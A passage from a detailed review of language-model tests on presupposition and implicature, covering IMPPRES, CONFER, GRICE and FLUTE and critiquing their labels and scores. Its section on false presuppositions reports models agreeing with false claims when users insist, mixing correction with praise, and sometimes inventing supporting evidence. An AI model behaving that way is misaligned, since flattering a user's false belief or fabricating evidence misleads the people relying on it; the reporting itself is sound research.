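The items with replaced names are the best evidence for Kabbara and Cheung's conclusion that the models relied on lexical and structural cues. Both models fell below chance (33%) because they kept matching "has a painting" to "painting" after the owner had changed, the same weakness the 2020 models showed on "Amy has a cat". The evidence from the removed nouns is more mixed. BERT labelled 37.2% of the original items "entailment" but only 0.4% once the noun was gone, so it did respond to the change. Its errors came from pairs it had originally labelled "contradiction". It kept that label for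 529 of the 941, although "Alice is amazing" does not contradict "Alice doesn't have a painting". The likely cue is the negation in the hypothesis.

Replacing names is a less reliable edit for some other triggers. If "It is Sandra who disliked the film" became "It is Helen who disliked the film", "Someone disliked the film" would still follow, and the new neutral label would be wrong. The drop from 63.0% to 15.8% that Kabbara and Cheung report for BERT on "It is X who" may therefore overstate the model's failure.

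They also read 100 randomly chosen items for each trigger. BERT correctly labelled every hypothesis containing "no one" a contradiction, but it was right on only 52.8% of the other "It is X who" items about existence. Among possessive items whose premise had the form "If ..., it's okay", it wrongly answered "entailment" 85% of the time. These percentages come from small numbers of items.

### When the "if" clause supplies the presupposition

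IMPPRES left out conditionals with the presupposition trigger in the second half, which raise a problem linguists have worked on since the 1970s.

- "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up." The listener concludes that John has a sister, whether or not he flies.
- "If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party." The listener does not conclude that Guy has a daughter. The "if" clause has already supposed it, so the possessive has what it needs and the speaker takes nothing for granted.

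In one family of theories, both sentences presuppose that if the first half is true, so is whatever the trigger requires. For Guy, this is "if Guy has a daughter, he has a daughter", which is trivially true, so these theories correctly predict that the speaker takes nothing for granted. For John, it is "if John flies to London, he has a sister", which is too weak, since listeners conclude that he has a sister. Linguists call this mismatch the *proviso problem* and have not agreed on a solution.

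Many sentences fall between the two. "If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" may mean that John owns a wetsuit, or only that he owns one if he dives. On a probabilistic account, listeners compare Pr(*p* | *c*), the probability of the presupposition *p* given background knowledge *c*, with Pr(*p* | *A*, *c*), its probability once they also assume the "if" clause *A*. Diving makes owning a wetsuit much more likely, so listeners tend to keep the condition. A flight to London does not change the probability of having a sister, so they drop the condition.

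### CONFER

Azin and colleagues built CONFER (2025) to cover this whole range. Linguists wrote templates and examples, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 filled in the templates from a list of 2,139 vocabulary items, which gave 3,600 conditionals with a possessive or "again" as the trigger. Each conditional appears on its own, after "It is not the case that", as a question, and after "Sam believes that", and each version is paired with the presupposition. A fifth pair combines the plain conditional with a contradictory hypothesis, for a total of 18,000 pairs.

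The five types differ in how the "if" clause relates to the presupposition. The table lists each type with three models' recall on its possessive items, which is roughly the share each model labelled correctly. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct were given only a prompt, while RoBERTa was trained on MultiNLI.

| "If" clause and presupposition | Example | Does it survive? | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | RoBERTa |
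|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter | No | 66% | 75% | 49% |
| "If" clause entails it | If the king has a son over 30, the king's son is bald | No | 72% | 86% | 43% |
| It entails the "if" clause | If John has children, he'll bring his four-year-old daughter | No | 72% | 75% | 47% |
| "If" clause suggests it | If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit | Disputed | 52% | 41% | 71% |
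| Unrelated | If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up | Yes | 54% | 12% | 85% |

RoBERTa did best where the presupposition survives and Llama did best where it does not, but neither seems to have taken the "if" clause into account. RoBERTa's scores are consistent with accepting the presupposition wherever the trigger appears, and Llama's with answering "neutral" to almost any conditional. GPT-4o distinguished the two cases somewhat better and scored 64% overall. Giving the models one worked example per type raised GPT-4o's score to 66% and lowered Llama's from 52% to 39%. The model that Azin and colleagues list as "DeepSeek-R1" scored 32%, but it was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, so its score is weak evidence about R1 itself.

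The prompt may have lowered the models' scores. Its instructions were to answer "entailment" only if the hypothesis must always be true, and a cautious reader could decide that a remark about an airport doesn't guarantee anything about John's family.

CONFER's labels also call for some caution. A linguist assigned them, and a second annotator who checked a fifth of the pairs agreed on 99.86%. That is much higher than NOPE's 81.5%, which suggests that both annotators applied a rule for each type, and so that CONFER measures agreement with a theory more than with ordinary readers. The fourth type is the least settled. One published example, "If George has a dog, I wonder how loud George's dog barks", belongs with the first type because the "if" clause states the presupposition.

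In a follow-up, *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) edited 900 CONFER pairs labelled "entailment". RoBERTa and DeBERTa labelled all the originals correctly, but so would a model that always answered "entailment". The edited items help distinguish such a model from one that recognises presuppositions. For example, "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Star Wars again" presupposes that she has seen *Star Wars*. Replacing *Star Wars* with *Titanic* in the premise removes that presupposition, so the right label for the same hypothesis becomes neutral. On items like this, the models gave the right label only 24% to 52% of the time.

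### People and models on the same conditionals

Newer models and a large human sample appear in Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, published in May 2026. The test has 90 sentences, built from 30 possessions or relatives such as a smartphone, a brother and a wetsuit. Each comes with a relevant, a somewhat relevant and an irrelevant "if" clause:

- If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit.
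- If Tim likes swimming, he will pack his wetsuit.
- If Sara likes coffee, she will forget her wetsuit.

First, 30 people rated how likely each combination was, which confirmed that the three levels differed. In the main study, 120 others read the sentences and rated from 0 to 7 how likely it was that Jack, Tim or Sara has a wetsuit. Half also saw a line of background, such as the character's home town. Two large commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two small open ones, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, got the same instructions, plus a request to reason step by step.

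People's ratings depended on both how common the possession was and whether the "if" clause was relevant to it. Without the background line, the fitted average rating was 5.3 for a common possession with a relevant clause and about 3.9 for a rare one with an irrelevant clause. An irrelevant clause lowered ratings much more for a rare possession, such as a wetsuit, than for a common one, such as a smartphone. The two larger models showed the opposite pattern.

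| Mean rating, no background line | Relevant | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.83 | 5.93 | 6.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.60 | 6.53 | 6.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.60 | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.37 | 6.20 | 6.03 |

Qwen's ranking of the items was closest to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.25 without background and 0.38 with it. GPT-5's ratings had no significant correlation with people's in either condition. Each model answered each item once, while the human figures average 60 people, so some of the mismatch is noise, but the direction of GPT-5's and Gemini's ratings is clear.

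GPT-5's rating of 6 for the sentence about Sara may not be a mistake. On the probabilistic account, a listener should accept the presupposition outright when the "if" clause is irrelevant to it. CONFER's labels follow the same rule. Liking coffee has nothing to do with wetsuits, so the sentence entails that Sara has one. The human participants seem to have judged instead how likely a coffee drinker is to own a wetsuit, a reading encouraged by the wording "How likely is it that the following statement is true?" GPT-5 would therefore lose marks here for an answer that CONFER counts as correct. Azin and colleagues read GPT-5's explanations as relying on the word "his" or "her" without considering the "if" clause. That may be true, but it can't be determined from the rating alone.

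They also had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4 grade the models' written reasoning against a checklist based on linguistic theory. GPT-5 and Gemini met over 60% of the criteria and the two small models about 40%, even though the small models matched people more closely. The grader agreed with two linguistics students on 79% of judgements. The higher scores could reflect better reasoning or just more fluent explanations of it.

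### Recognising a presupposition and resisting a false one

All these tests measure whether a model can identify what a speaker takes for granted. Chatbot users also need a good reply when what they take for granted is false. Suppose a user asks why the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile (it stands to the west). A good reply takes three steps.

1. Work out that the question presupposes that the Sphinx stands east of the Nile.
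2. Judge that this is false.
3. Tell the user, who did not ask.

Accommodation pulls against the third step, so a model that is good at the first may for that reason answer the question as posed.

Models can fail to recognize or reject false presuppositions. *CREPE* is a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. In tests reported in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B judged directly whether each question's premise was sound. Its average score was only slightly higher for sound questions (0.93) than for those with a false premise (0.84). In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker and Lachenmaier (2025) found that GPT-4o and two smaller models also struggled with false presuppositions about politics, and that their performance depended on the linguistic construction.

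Models sometimes fail to object to false statements even when they can recognize them as false. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on the same false statements in two kinds of prompt. One kind asked whether the statement was true. In the other, a student or professor quoted the statement and asked for search terms or papers on the subject. Most models objected less often to the second kind, although they could spot many of the errors when asked directly. Across five languages, 65.3% of replies to the students and professors contained some objection, and 29.4% mixed objection with praise or agreement. In an experiment with 300 people, such mixed replies sometimes failed to correct the false belief.

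### Queries that press a claim harder

How much a user insists also matters. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, May 2026) measured this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, some true, some false and a few mixed. It turned each claim into five queries. At level 0, the user asks the model to verify the claim. At level 1, the user mentions having heard it. At level 2, the user calls it widely accepted and asks for more evidence. At level 3, the user asks for help with an article confirming it, and at level 4, the user demands a report confirming it.

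A reply counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one or stayed neutral on a mixed one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B judged the replies, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases and false alarms) of 0.93 against human annotators. It was also one of the models tested, but a judge model from another developer largely agreed with it.

| Model and setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | False claims, 0 | False claims, 4 |
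|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, thinking off | 59.5% | 62.3% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 72.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium thinking | 70.6% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.2% | 54.5% | 78.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking off | 71.1% | 70.2% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking on | 72.2% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 69.0% | 78.9% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal thinking | 72.3% | 72.7% | 70.9% | 58.2% | 66.6% | 79.2% | 54.3% |
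| GPT-5 Mini, medium thinking | 73.3% | 73.2% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 68.4% | 79.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking off | 80.7% | 80.1% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 68.5% | 82.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on | 81.2% | 80.7% | 80.2% | 78.6% | 73.9% | 84.0% | 58.8% |

Overall accuracy doesn't show most of the effect. From level 0 to level 4, the accuracy of GPT-OSS with thinking off fell from 59.5% to 44.9% on all claims, but from 72.7% to 15.5% on false ones. Its accuracy on true claims rose from 46.8% to 75.7% because it had become more likely to agree with any claim, not because it knew more about the true ones.

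Thinking raised the overall accuracy of every model in the table, but the trend remained. At level 3, however, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on false claims from 73.6% to 68.1%. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS or Qwen had supported a false claim, and the reasoning behind them. In 57%, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but still agreed with the claim. In about 12%, it invented evidence, almost always at levels 3 and 4.

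The five levels, however, measure different things. Levels 1 and 2 mostly assert the claim rather than presuppose it in the linguistic sense. Levels 3 and 4 add an instruction to write something, which a model may follow as it would if told to write a one-sided speech. The steep drop at these levels combines deference to the user's belief with obedience to the user's request, and only the deference concerns presupposition.

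Tests of this kind also need true claims, which Sathyanathan and colleagues included and many others leave out. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared methods for getting models to catch false presuppositions and found that the better a method did on questions containing them, the worse it tended to do on ordinary questions. They traced the problem to fact-checking. With web search, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96 of 100 false presuppositions in questions about cancer but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. It accepted 76% of true presuppositions about simpler facts from Wikidata.

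Wang and colleagues judged that about 13 of 100 sampled real chatbot queries rested on a false presupposition. When results are weighted by that proportion, answering the question directly beat every method designed to catch false presuppositions. The proportion is probably higher in fields such as medicine, where people know less about what they are asking and where accepting a false premise can do more harm than making a needless correction.

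## GRICE: implied answers in generated dialogues

The scalar items in IMPPRES have no surrounding conversation to make the stronger word relevant. In a dialogue, a question can do this. If Alice asks whether all the apples are in the kitchen and Bob replies "Some are", she can infer that some apples are elsewhere, because she asked about "all" and he chose the weaker word. *GRICE* (Zheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) is a large test set of short dialogues like this one. A program writes every line, and no human annotator labels the answers.

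### A small world and a grammar

Each dialogue starts from a simulated world, an idea that Zheng and colleagues took from bAbI, a 2016 set of toy reasoning tasks. A program fills the world at random.

1. It puts objects in places and gives each a number, such as four apples in the kitchen.
2. It gives each person a place where he or she was earlier.
3. For each object, it picks someone who was in the same place and records that this person put the object there.

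A grammar then turns these facts into conversation. It works like a branching form. At some points the program chooses one branch out of several, such as a question about where an object is or about how many there are. At others it must complete every part, since a turn needs both a question and an answer. The grammar has five levels:

- **Conversational context:** the state of the world and of the dialogue so far.
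- **Subtopic:** where a person was, what a person did, where an object is, or how many there are.
- **Utterance type:** the form of the question ("where" or yes-or-no) and of the answer, which may be plain or carry an implicature.
- **Speech template:** a sentence with gaps, such as "Did you put the ... in the ...?"
- **Named entity:** the words that fill the gaps, such as "apples" and "kitchen".

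The choices made for one turn limit the next, which keeps the dialogue consistent. To vary the wording, the program replaces "put" with "left", "dropped" or "placed", and "went" with "travelled", "journeyed" or "walked". It uses "he", "them" and "there" for people, things and places already mentioned, and shortens some follow-up questions, so "Where are the apples?" becomes "What about the apples?" A model therefore has to work out what the pronouns refer to before it can recover any implicature.

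The pronouns are sometimes ambiguous. In one example, Alice asks whether Bob put the apples "there", meaning the dining room, and he replies that he was in the kitchen. She then asks, "Are all the oranges there?" In the answer key, "there" means the kitchen, but Alice could just as well still mean the dining room.

### Five kinds of implied answer

Zheng and colleagues distinguish five types of implicature. The last column gives each type's share of the answers in the training data. The remaining 27.3% are plain answers.

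| Type | Alice asks | Bob replies | Recovered meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Where did you see the apples? | There is a basket in the kitchen. | The apples are in the kitchen. | 9.9% |
| Strengthening | Are some of the apples in the kitchen? | All of them are there. | All of the apples, not only some, are in the kitchen. | 22.5% |
| Limiting | Are all the apples in the kitchen? | Some are. | Not all apples are in the kitchen. | 6.3% |
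| Ignorance | Where did you see Jack? | He was in the kitchen or the bedroom. | Bob does not know where Jack was. | 23.5% |
| Close-but | Did you put the apples in the kitchen? | I was in the living room. | Bob did not put them there. | 10.5% |

Limiting implicatures are the scalar kind that IMPPRES concentrates on, and they are the rarest here.

The strengthening example is not an implicature by the usual test, because Bob cannot say "All of them are there" and then add that some are missing without contradicting himself. His words entail the recovered meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for implicatures that the speaker's words entail. For example, someone who answers "Is Tom 65 or blind?" with "Tom is 65" implies that Tom is one or the other. On that view, Bob implies that the answer to Alice's question is yes, but GRICE's recovered meaning is what he said outright.

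"He broke a finger", which the encyclopedia takes from Laurence Horn, is a better example of strengthening. Listeners conclude that the finger was his own, although the words leave this open. Strengthening accounts for 31% of the replies that GRICE counts as implicatures. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many of these are entailments like "All of them are there", so the share of entailments in the data is unknown but could be large.

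The close-but example is also an odd fit. Wayne Davis, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on implicature, illustrates this type with a question about whether the Ethiopians won any gold medals and the reply that they won some silver ones, a near miss for gold. Bob's presence in the living room is an alibi, which better fits the definition of a relevance implicature. The alibi is conclusive in the simulated world, because the program only names someone who was in the kitchen as the person who put the apples there. A model could learn this regularity from the training dialogues without considering why Bob mentions the living room.

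The examples of ignorance raise a similar doubt. In ordinary conversation, the listener must judge whether a speaker who says "some" knows about the rest. In GRICE's examples, the wording is enough to tell, because "some" is paired with "not all", while "or" and "at least" are paired with not knowing.

### From the world to the answer options

One dialogue is based on two facts: the oranges are in the kitchen, and Jack put them there before he went to the bedroom. The program first generates a question about an object's location, "Where are the oranges?", and Bob replies that Jack said he saw some in the kitchen. The program then generates a yes-or-no question about a person's action and replaces the names with pronouns, giving "Did he put them there?" Bob answers, "He put them there and went to the bedroom."

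The recovered meaning is "Jack put the oranges in the kitchen and then went to the bedroom." It replaces the pronouns in Bob's reply with names and changes "and" to "and then". Only the second change is an implicature. Bob's sentence is strictly true whichever event came first, but under Grice's maxim of Manner speakers should be orderly, so a listener assumes that Bob told the events in sequence. Bob could withdraw the implicature by adding "though not in that order".

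The program also collects wrong options, which it makes in four ways.

| How the program makes the option | Example | What a model needs to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Right statement, wrong person or thing | Bob put the oranges in the kitchen and then went to the bedroom. | Who "he" is |
| True but irrelevant | Jack was in the bedroom. | What Alice asked |
| False fact from the dialogue | The oranges are in the bedroom. | Where the oranges are |
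| Near miss from a hand-written pattern | Jack went to the bedroom and then put the oranges in the kitchen. | The order of events |

Each item has the right answer and three wrong ones drawn at random from this pool. In this dialogue, only the near miss tests the implicature. A model can eliminate the others by following pronouns and remembering where the fruit is, so if the draw includes no near miss, it needs no pragmatic inference. None of the four strategies is designed to produce the most revealing distractor, the literal reading, which here would be that Jack did both things in either order.

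### Two tasks and how Zheng and colleagues scored them

In the first task, *implicature recovery*, the model reads the dialogue up to a given reply and chooses what that reply implies from four options. Zheng and colleagues scored the task in two ways, both based on how the model ranks the options.

- **R@1** (recall at 1) is the share of items on which the model ranks the right option first. With one right answer per item, it is the same as accuracy.
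- **Mean reciprocal rank** (MRR) also gives partial credit when the right option comes second, third or fourth. It equals (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*, where *N* is the number of items and *r* is the rank of the right option on each.

If a model ranks the right option first on two of four items, second on one and fourth on one, its R@1 is 50% and its MRR is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4, or about 0.69. Randomly ordering the four options would score 25% and about 0.52 on average.

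The models did this task in two settings. In the easier one, the model compared its representation of the dialogue with each option and picked the closest match. In the harder one, it learned to write the recovered meaning and ranked the options by the probability it assigned to each one's text.

The second task, *conversational reasoning*, asks questions with one-word answers. If Bob says that the oranges may be in the kitchen or the patio, and that Jack put the apples in the kitchen and went to the bedroom, the questions might be "Where are the apples?" (kitchen), "Who moved the apples?" (Jack) and "Does Bob know where the oranges are?" (no). Questions like the last one follow *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018), which adapted psychologists' tests of whether children can reason about other people's beliefs. The model picks a word from its whole vocabulary, so a random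 guess would almost never be right. A model that always gave a common answer would do better, but Zheng and colleagues do not report by how much.

GRICE has 6,000 generated dialogues for training and 4,000 for development, each with ten turns and three questions. The test set has 5,000 dialogues, 1,000 for each type of implicature, and each dialogue has three to five turns and one question.

### The 2021 results

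GRICE tested five models, which are now only of historical interest. Four were neural networks designed to process sequences or to relate stored facts to a question. The strongest of these, the memory network, stores each earlier turn as a separate entry, compares the current question with every entry, and combines the most relevant ones into an answer. The fifth was a smaller version of BERT than the one tested on IMPPRES, and it was tested only on the second task. The human scores come from forty people, twenty for each task, on 100 dialogues.

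| | Recovery, R@1 | Recovery, MRR | One-word questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (reads words in sequence) | 83.5% | 0.91 | 55.8% |
| Entity network | 91.2% | 0.95 | 53.2% |
| Relation network | 95.3% | 0.96 | 65.5% |
| Memory network | 97.3% | 0.99 | 67.3% |
| BERT | – | – | 71.1% |
| Memory network with inference module | – | – | 73.1% |
| People | 98.5% | – | 97.5% |

One of the relation network's reported figures must be wrong, because its MRR of 0.9602 is too low for its accuracy of 95.33%. Even a model that ranked the right option last on every item it missed would have an MRR of 0.965.

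The memory network scored within 1.2 points of people on recovery. When it had to write the recovered meaning, its score fell from 97.3% to 88.8%, and the LSTM's fell from 83.5% to 65.0%. BERT, the best model without extra help, scored 26 points below people on the one-word questions. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a model can do well on recovery without understanding the conversation well enough to use it.

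That may be right, but the tasks also differ in other ways. Implicature recovery concerns a single reply and gives the model four options, most of which it can reject on the facts. The questions can be about anything in the dialogue and come with no options. A model that loses track of who moved what will answer them badly even if it understands implicatures.

To test their explanation, Zheng and colleagues gave the memory network an inference module.

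1. They trained an extra component to produce the recovered meaning from the dialogue, as in the harder setting of the first task.
2. They attached this component to the memory network.
3. The combined model used both to answer the one-word questions.

Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.1%, which put the memory network ahead of BERT even though BERT was pretrained on a large body of text. Zheng and colleagues report a gain of more than 25% for certain types of implicature. Each type makes up a fifth of the test set, so if they mean percentage points, one such type would account for at least 5 of the 5.8 points gained overall, and the other types would have gained very little on average.

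The rise shows that the recovered meanings contain useful information, but they replace pronouns with names as well as spelling out implicatures. After "Jack put them there", a model can answer "Who moved the apples?" once it knows what "them" refers to, without inferring any implicature. Zheng and colleagues did not report results for a second module trained only to replace the pronouns, which would have shown how much of the gain came from that.

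### Training and testing on the same grammar

The more serious limit on these results is that the training and test dialogues came from the same generator. Jeretič and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping IMPPRES out of training. GRICE's relevance example depends on knowing that people keep apples in baskets, but a model trained on thousands of generated dialogues could instead learn to pair "There is a basket in the kitchen" with "The apples are in the kitchen" and score just as well.

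The dialogues in the paper involve three people (Alice, Bob and Jack), three kinds of fruit and five places, and this small vocabulary makes their patterns easier to learn. Zheng and colleagues themselves suspect that the models memorised patterns of words and could not apply what they had learned to new conversations. They could have tested this by leaving one type of implicature, or some of the templates, out of the training data, but they did not. The memory network's score of 97.3% therefore shows that it learned this grammar, but is weak evidence of how well it would do on other dialogues.

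A model can also answer questions about belief without reasoning about beliefs. When Bob says that the oranges may be in the kitchen or the patio, a model can answer "no" to "Does Bob know where the oranges are?" because it has learned to associate "or" with "no". Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, had already found that models could solve earlier sets of belief questions through regularities in the data. Psychologists testing children's understanding of belief guard against lucky answers by asking several questions, including where an object really is. GRICE scores each question separately, so a model gets full credit for answering "no" even if it cannot name the two places Bob mentioned.

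Minimal pairs, in which the same reply follows different questions, would be a fairer test of whether models use context. Zheng and colleagues point out that "I was in the kitchen" means no when Alice has asked whether Bob put the apples in the dining room, and yes when she has asked whether he was in the kitchen. But their scores do not compare such pairs, so they do not show whether a model got both right.

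### The argument over synthetic dialogue

Zheng and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their dialogues are unnatural and gave three replies. First, the unnatural features have nothing to do with implicature, which is what the dataset tests. Second, most snippets of everyday conversation contain at most one implicature, too few for a demanding test. Third, implicatures in natural conversation have no fixed form, so experts would have to write out what each one means, which would introduce errors and uncertainty.

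The first reply is the weakest. Implicature depends on the purpose of a conversation, and Alice and Bob have no purpose beyond reporting where things are. When Barb says "I have to work" instead of "no", she may be trying to spare Alan's feelings, but Bob mentions a basket instead of the apples because the program happened to choose that type of answer. A model can learn from GRICE which meanings go with which wordings, but not why people speak indirectly.

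A later dataset gives some support to the other two. *DiPlomat* (Li, Zhu and Zheng, 2023) uses real dialogues from twenty years of American public radio interviews, in which crowd workers marked the turns whose intended meaning differed from the literal one. On average, they marked 1.56 of the 4.1 turns in a dialogue, even though Li and colleagues had searched for passages with idioms, exaggeration and the like. By contrast, nearly three quarters of the replies in GRICE's training data carry an implicature, by Zheng and colleagues' count. Labelling was also difficult. After a second group of workers checked the explanations, Li and colleagues dropped 1,692 of the 5,869 dialogues.

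*DiPlomat*, a later paper with the same first author as *GRICE* (Zheng), describes GRICE's data as lacking diversity and "exhibiting conspicuous patterns". Hand labelling was feasible in 2021, since George and Mamidi's *Conversational implicatures in English dialogue* (2019) had already written out the implicatures in dialogues from film scripts and the listening sections of English tests. LUDWIG, a later set of natural yes-or-no replies, contains only single exchanges, whereas GRICE has longer conversations.

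Researchers have since tested models on GRICE without using its training data. Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *PUB*, gave instruction-tuned models 2,000 of its recovery items and 2,000 of its yes-or-no questions, the latter chosen because they contain words such as "there" whose reference depends on context. Tsvilodub and colleagues reused the yes-or-no questions in 2026. This removes the main objection to the 2021 scores, that models may have learned the patterns of GRICE's grammar from the training data. The dataset still has entailments under "strengthening" and distractors that are easy to reject.

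## FLUTE: figurative sentences with explanations

In both IMPPRES and GRICE, a model can pick the right answer without making the inference that the item targets. Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2022) tried to make this harder in *FLUTE* by requiring the model to label each sentence pair and write a sentence explaining the label. Their test set covers sarcasm, simile, metaphor and idiom. The pairs follow the NLI format, but the only labels are entailment and contradiction, so random guessing scores 50%.

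### Why the literal sentences came from GPT-3

Some of the same researchers had built an earlier test that turned out to be too easy. *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) presented over 12,500 NLI pairs made from five existing collections of similes, metaphors and ironic messages. RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI, scored 85.5% on the similes, 88.1% on the metaphors, and 94.8% and 93.4% on two sets that paired an ironic message with its intended meaning.

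The irony scores are less impressive than they look because every pair in one set and 93% of the pairs in the other had the label "not entailed". A model that always gave this answer would have scored 100% and 93%. According to the 2021 paper, people who restate an ironic message literally mostly replace one word with its opposite ("flattering" with "disgusting") or add "not", and this contrast may also be enough for a model to guess the label.

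FLUTE used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to write the literal sentences because the model's paraphrases changed more of the wording. People then checked and corrected the sentences.

### How the pairs were made

The sarcastic sentences took the most human work.

1. The researchers took literal sentences from a collection of conversations about emotional situations, choosing those with a negative emotion such as anger or embarrassment.
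2. GPT-3 received each sentence with its emotion and wrote a livelier paraphrase. Three experts checked the result and had GPT-3 try again if it fell short, up to three rounds in all. Only 15% passed in the first round.
3. Crowd workers made the smallest edit that would turn the paraphrase into sarcasm, often by replacing one word with its opposite. Two workers edited each paraphrase, so 1,339 paraphrases produced 2,678 sarcastic sentences.
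4. The experts checked these as well and edited 25% of them.

One premise in FLUTE is "My next door neighbors are always arguing in our shared hallway." In GPT-3's paraphrase, having to hear them is "so annoying", and the pair is labeled entailment. A crowd worker made the paraphrase sarcastic by changing "annoying" to "pleasant", and the new pair is labeled contradiction. GPT-3 did not write the sarcasm because its attempts drifted from the original meaning or contained stereotypes and toxic content.

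For the similes, the researchers took existing sentences and replaced each simile with the property it conveys, so "like a steam sauna" became "hot and moist". GPT-3 paraphrased the result and then inverted the property to make a contradiction. The experts accepted 720 paraphrases and 642 contradictions. To reach 750 of each, the researchers added 108 examples from Fig-QA, a set of human-written figurative sentences, choosing those that were hardest for RoBERTa. Many of these were ironic, such as "I'm sharp as a pillow".

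The 750 metaphors also came from earlier datasets, some of which built non-entailed pairs by reusing the verb in another sense. One such pair was "He absorbed the knowledge or beliefs of his tribe" and "He absorbed the beverages of his tribe". A model can reject that pair without interpreting the metaphor, because beverages are not beliefs. For FLUTE, GPT-3 paraphrased each metaphor and then inverted the paraphrase, so that the contradiction would depend on the metaphor's meaning.

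For idioms, GPT-3 received each idiom with its dictionary meaning and wrote a paraphrase and its opposite together. The table gives one example from each of the three categories, with the idiom pair shortened.

| Category | Figurative hypothesis | Premise that entails it | Premise that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simile | The assembly hall was now like a steam sauna. | The assembly hall was now hot and moist. | The assembly hall was now cold and dry. |
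| Metaphor | He absorbed the knowledge or beliefs of his tribe. | He mentally assimilated the knowledge or beliefs of his tribe. | He utterly decimated his tribe's most deeply held beliefs. |
| Idiom | Lady Southridge was trying to grasp at straws. | She was trying desperately to salvage a bleak situation. | She was doing nothing to change a bleak situation. |

GPT-3 also drafted the explanations. It was given each pair and the correct label, and generated a sentence justifying the label. The experts corrected these sentences where necessary. Idiom explanations needed the fewest corrections, probably because the dictionary meaning already supplied most of the content.

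| Category | Entailment | Contradiction | Total | Explanations that experts edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, with literal paraphrases | 1,339 | 2,678 | 4,017 | 21% |
| Simile | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | 27% |
| Metaphor | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | 40% |
| Idiom | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10% |

GPT-3 helped write FLUTE, so *LMs stand their Ground* (2023) used Fig-QA instead, on the grounds that using a language model to write a test set introduces a bias.

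### What the labels follow

For simile, metaphor and idiom, the label depends on the figurative meaning. Someone who took "grasp at straws" literally would see no link between straws and a bleak situation, so they would have no reason to choose entailment.

FLUTE labels its sarcastic pairs by their literal meaning instead. A speaker who says how pleasant it is to hear her neighbours argue means that it is annoying. The literal paraphrase, "It's so annoying ...", is labelled entailment, and the sarcastic sentence would be too if FLUTE treated sarcasm the way it treats idioms. Chakrabarty and colleagues explain in a footnote that sarcasm is the opposite of the literal meaning and so yields only contradictions, which is why they included the literal paraphrases.

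The following point about the scores is an inference from this rule, not a reported finding. A model could read the sarcastic sentence in at least three ways.

| How the model reads "It's so pleasant to have to hear my neighbors argue" | Its answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As sincere praise | Contradiction | Correct |
| As sarcasm, but it judges only the words | Contradiction | Correct |
| As sarcasm, and it judges what the speaker means | Entailment | Wrong |

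A model can therefore score 100% on these pairs without ever noticing sarcasm, or fail despite understanding it perfectly. A high score can show that the model has some everyday knowledge. The premise does not mention annoyance, so the model needs to know that people dislike listening to their neighbours argue. A human listener needs the same knowledge to suspect sarcasm, but must then work out what the speaker actually means, which FLUTE's labels do not test.

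A model may not even need the everyday knowledge. The premises all come from sentences with negative emotions, so the faithful paraphrases tend to be complaints and the sarcastic versions tend to sound pleased. A model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis sounds cheerful about something bad, without reading the premise.

FLUTE's reference explanations do not always identify sarcasm. The explanation for the cheerful neighbour sentence is that arguing can be disruptive, so considering it pleasant "is not really accurate". This takes the speaker literally. Other explanations do identify the sarcasm, including one about a person who wore two different pairs of socks to work and felt "like a fashion guru".

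The 2021 tests also measured irony detection more directly. The premise reported that a named person had tweeted something, and the hypothesis was that this person was being ironic. RoBERTa scored 52.8%, compared with 51.9% for always answering "not entailed". The low score may partly reflect the rigid template, which was very different from the model's MultiNLI training pairs, so it is weak evidence that the model could not detect irony at all. But it does show that a model can score about 94% on ironic pairs and still fail to identify ironic tweets in this format.

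### Scoring the label and the explanation together

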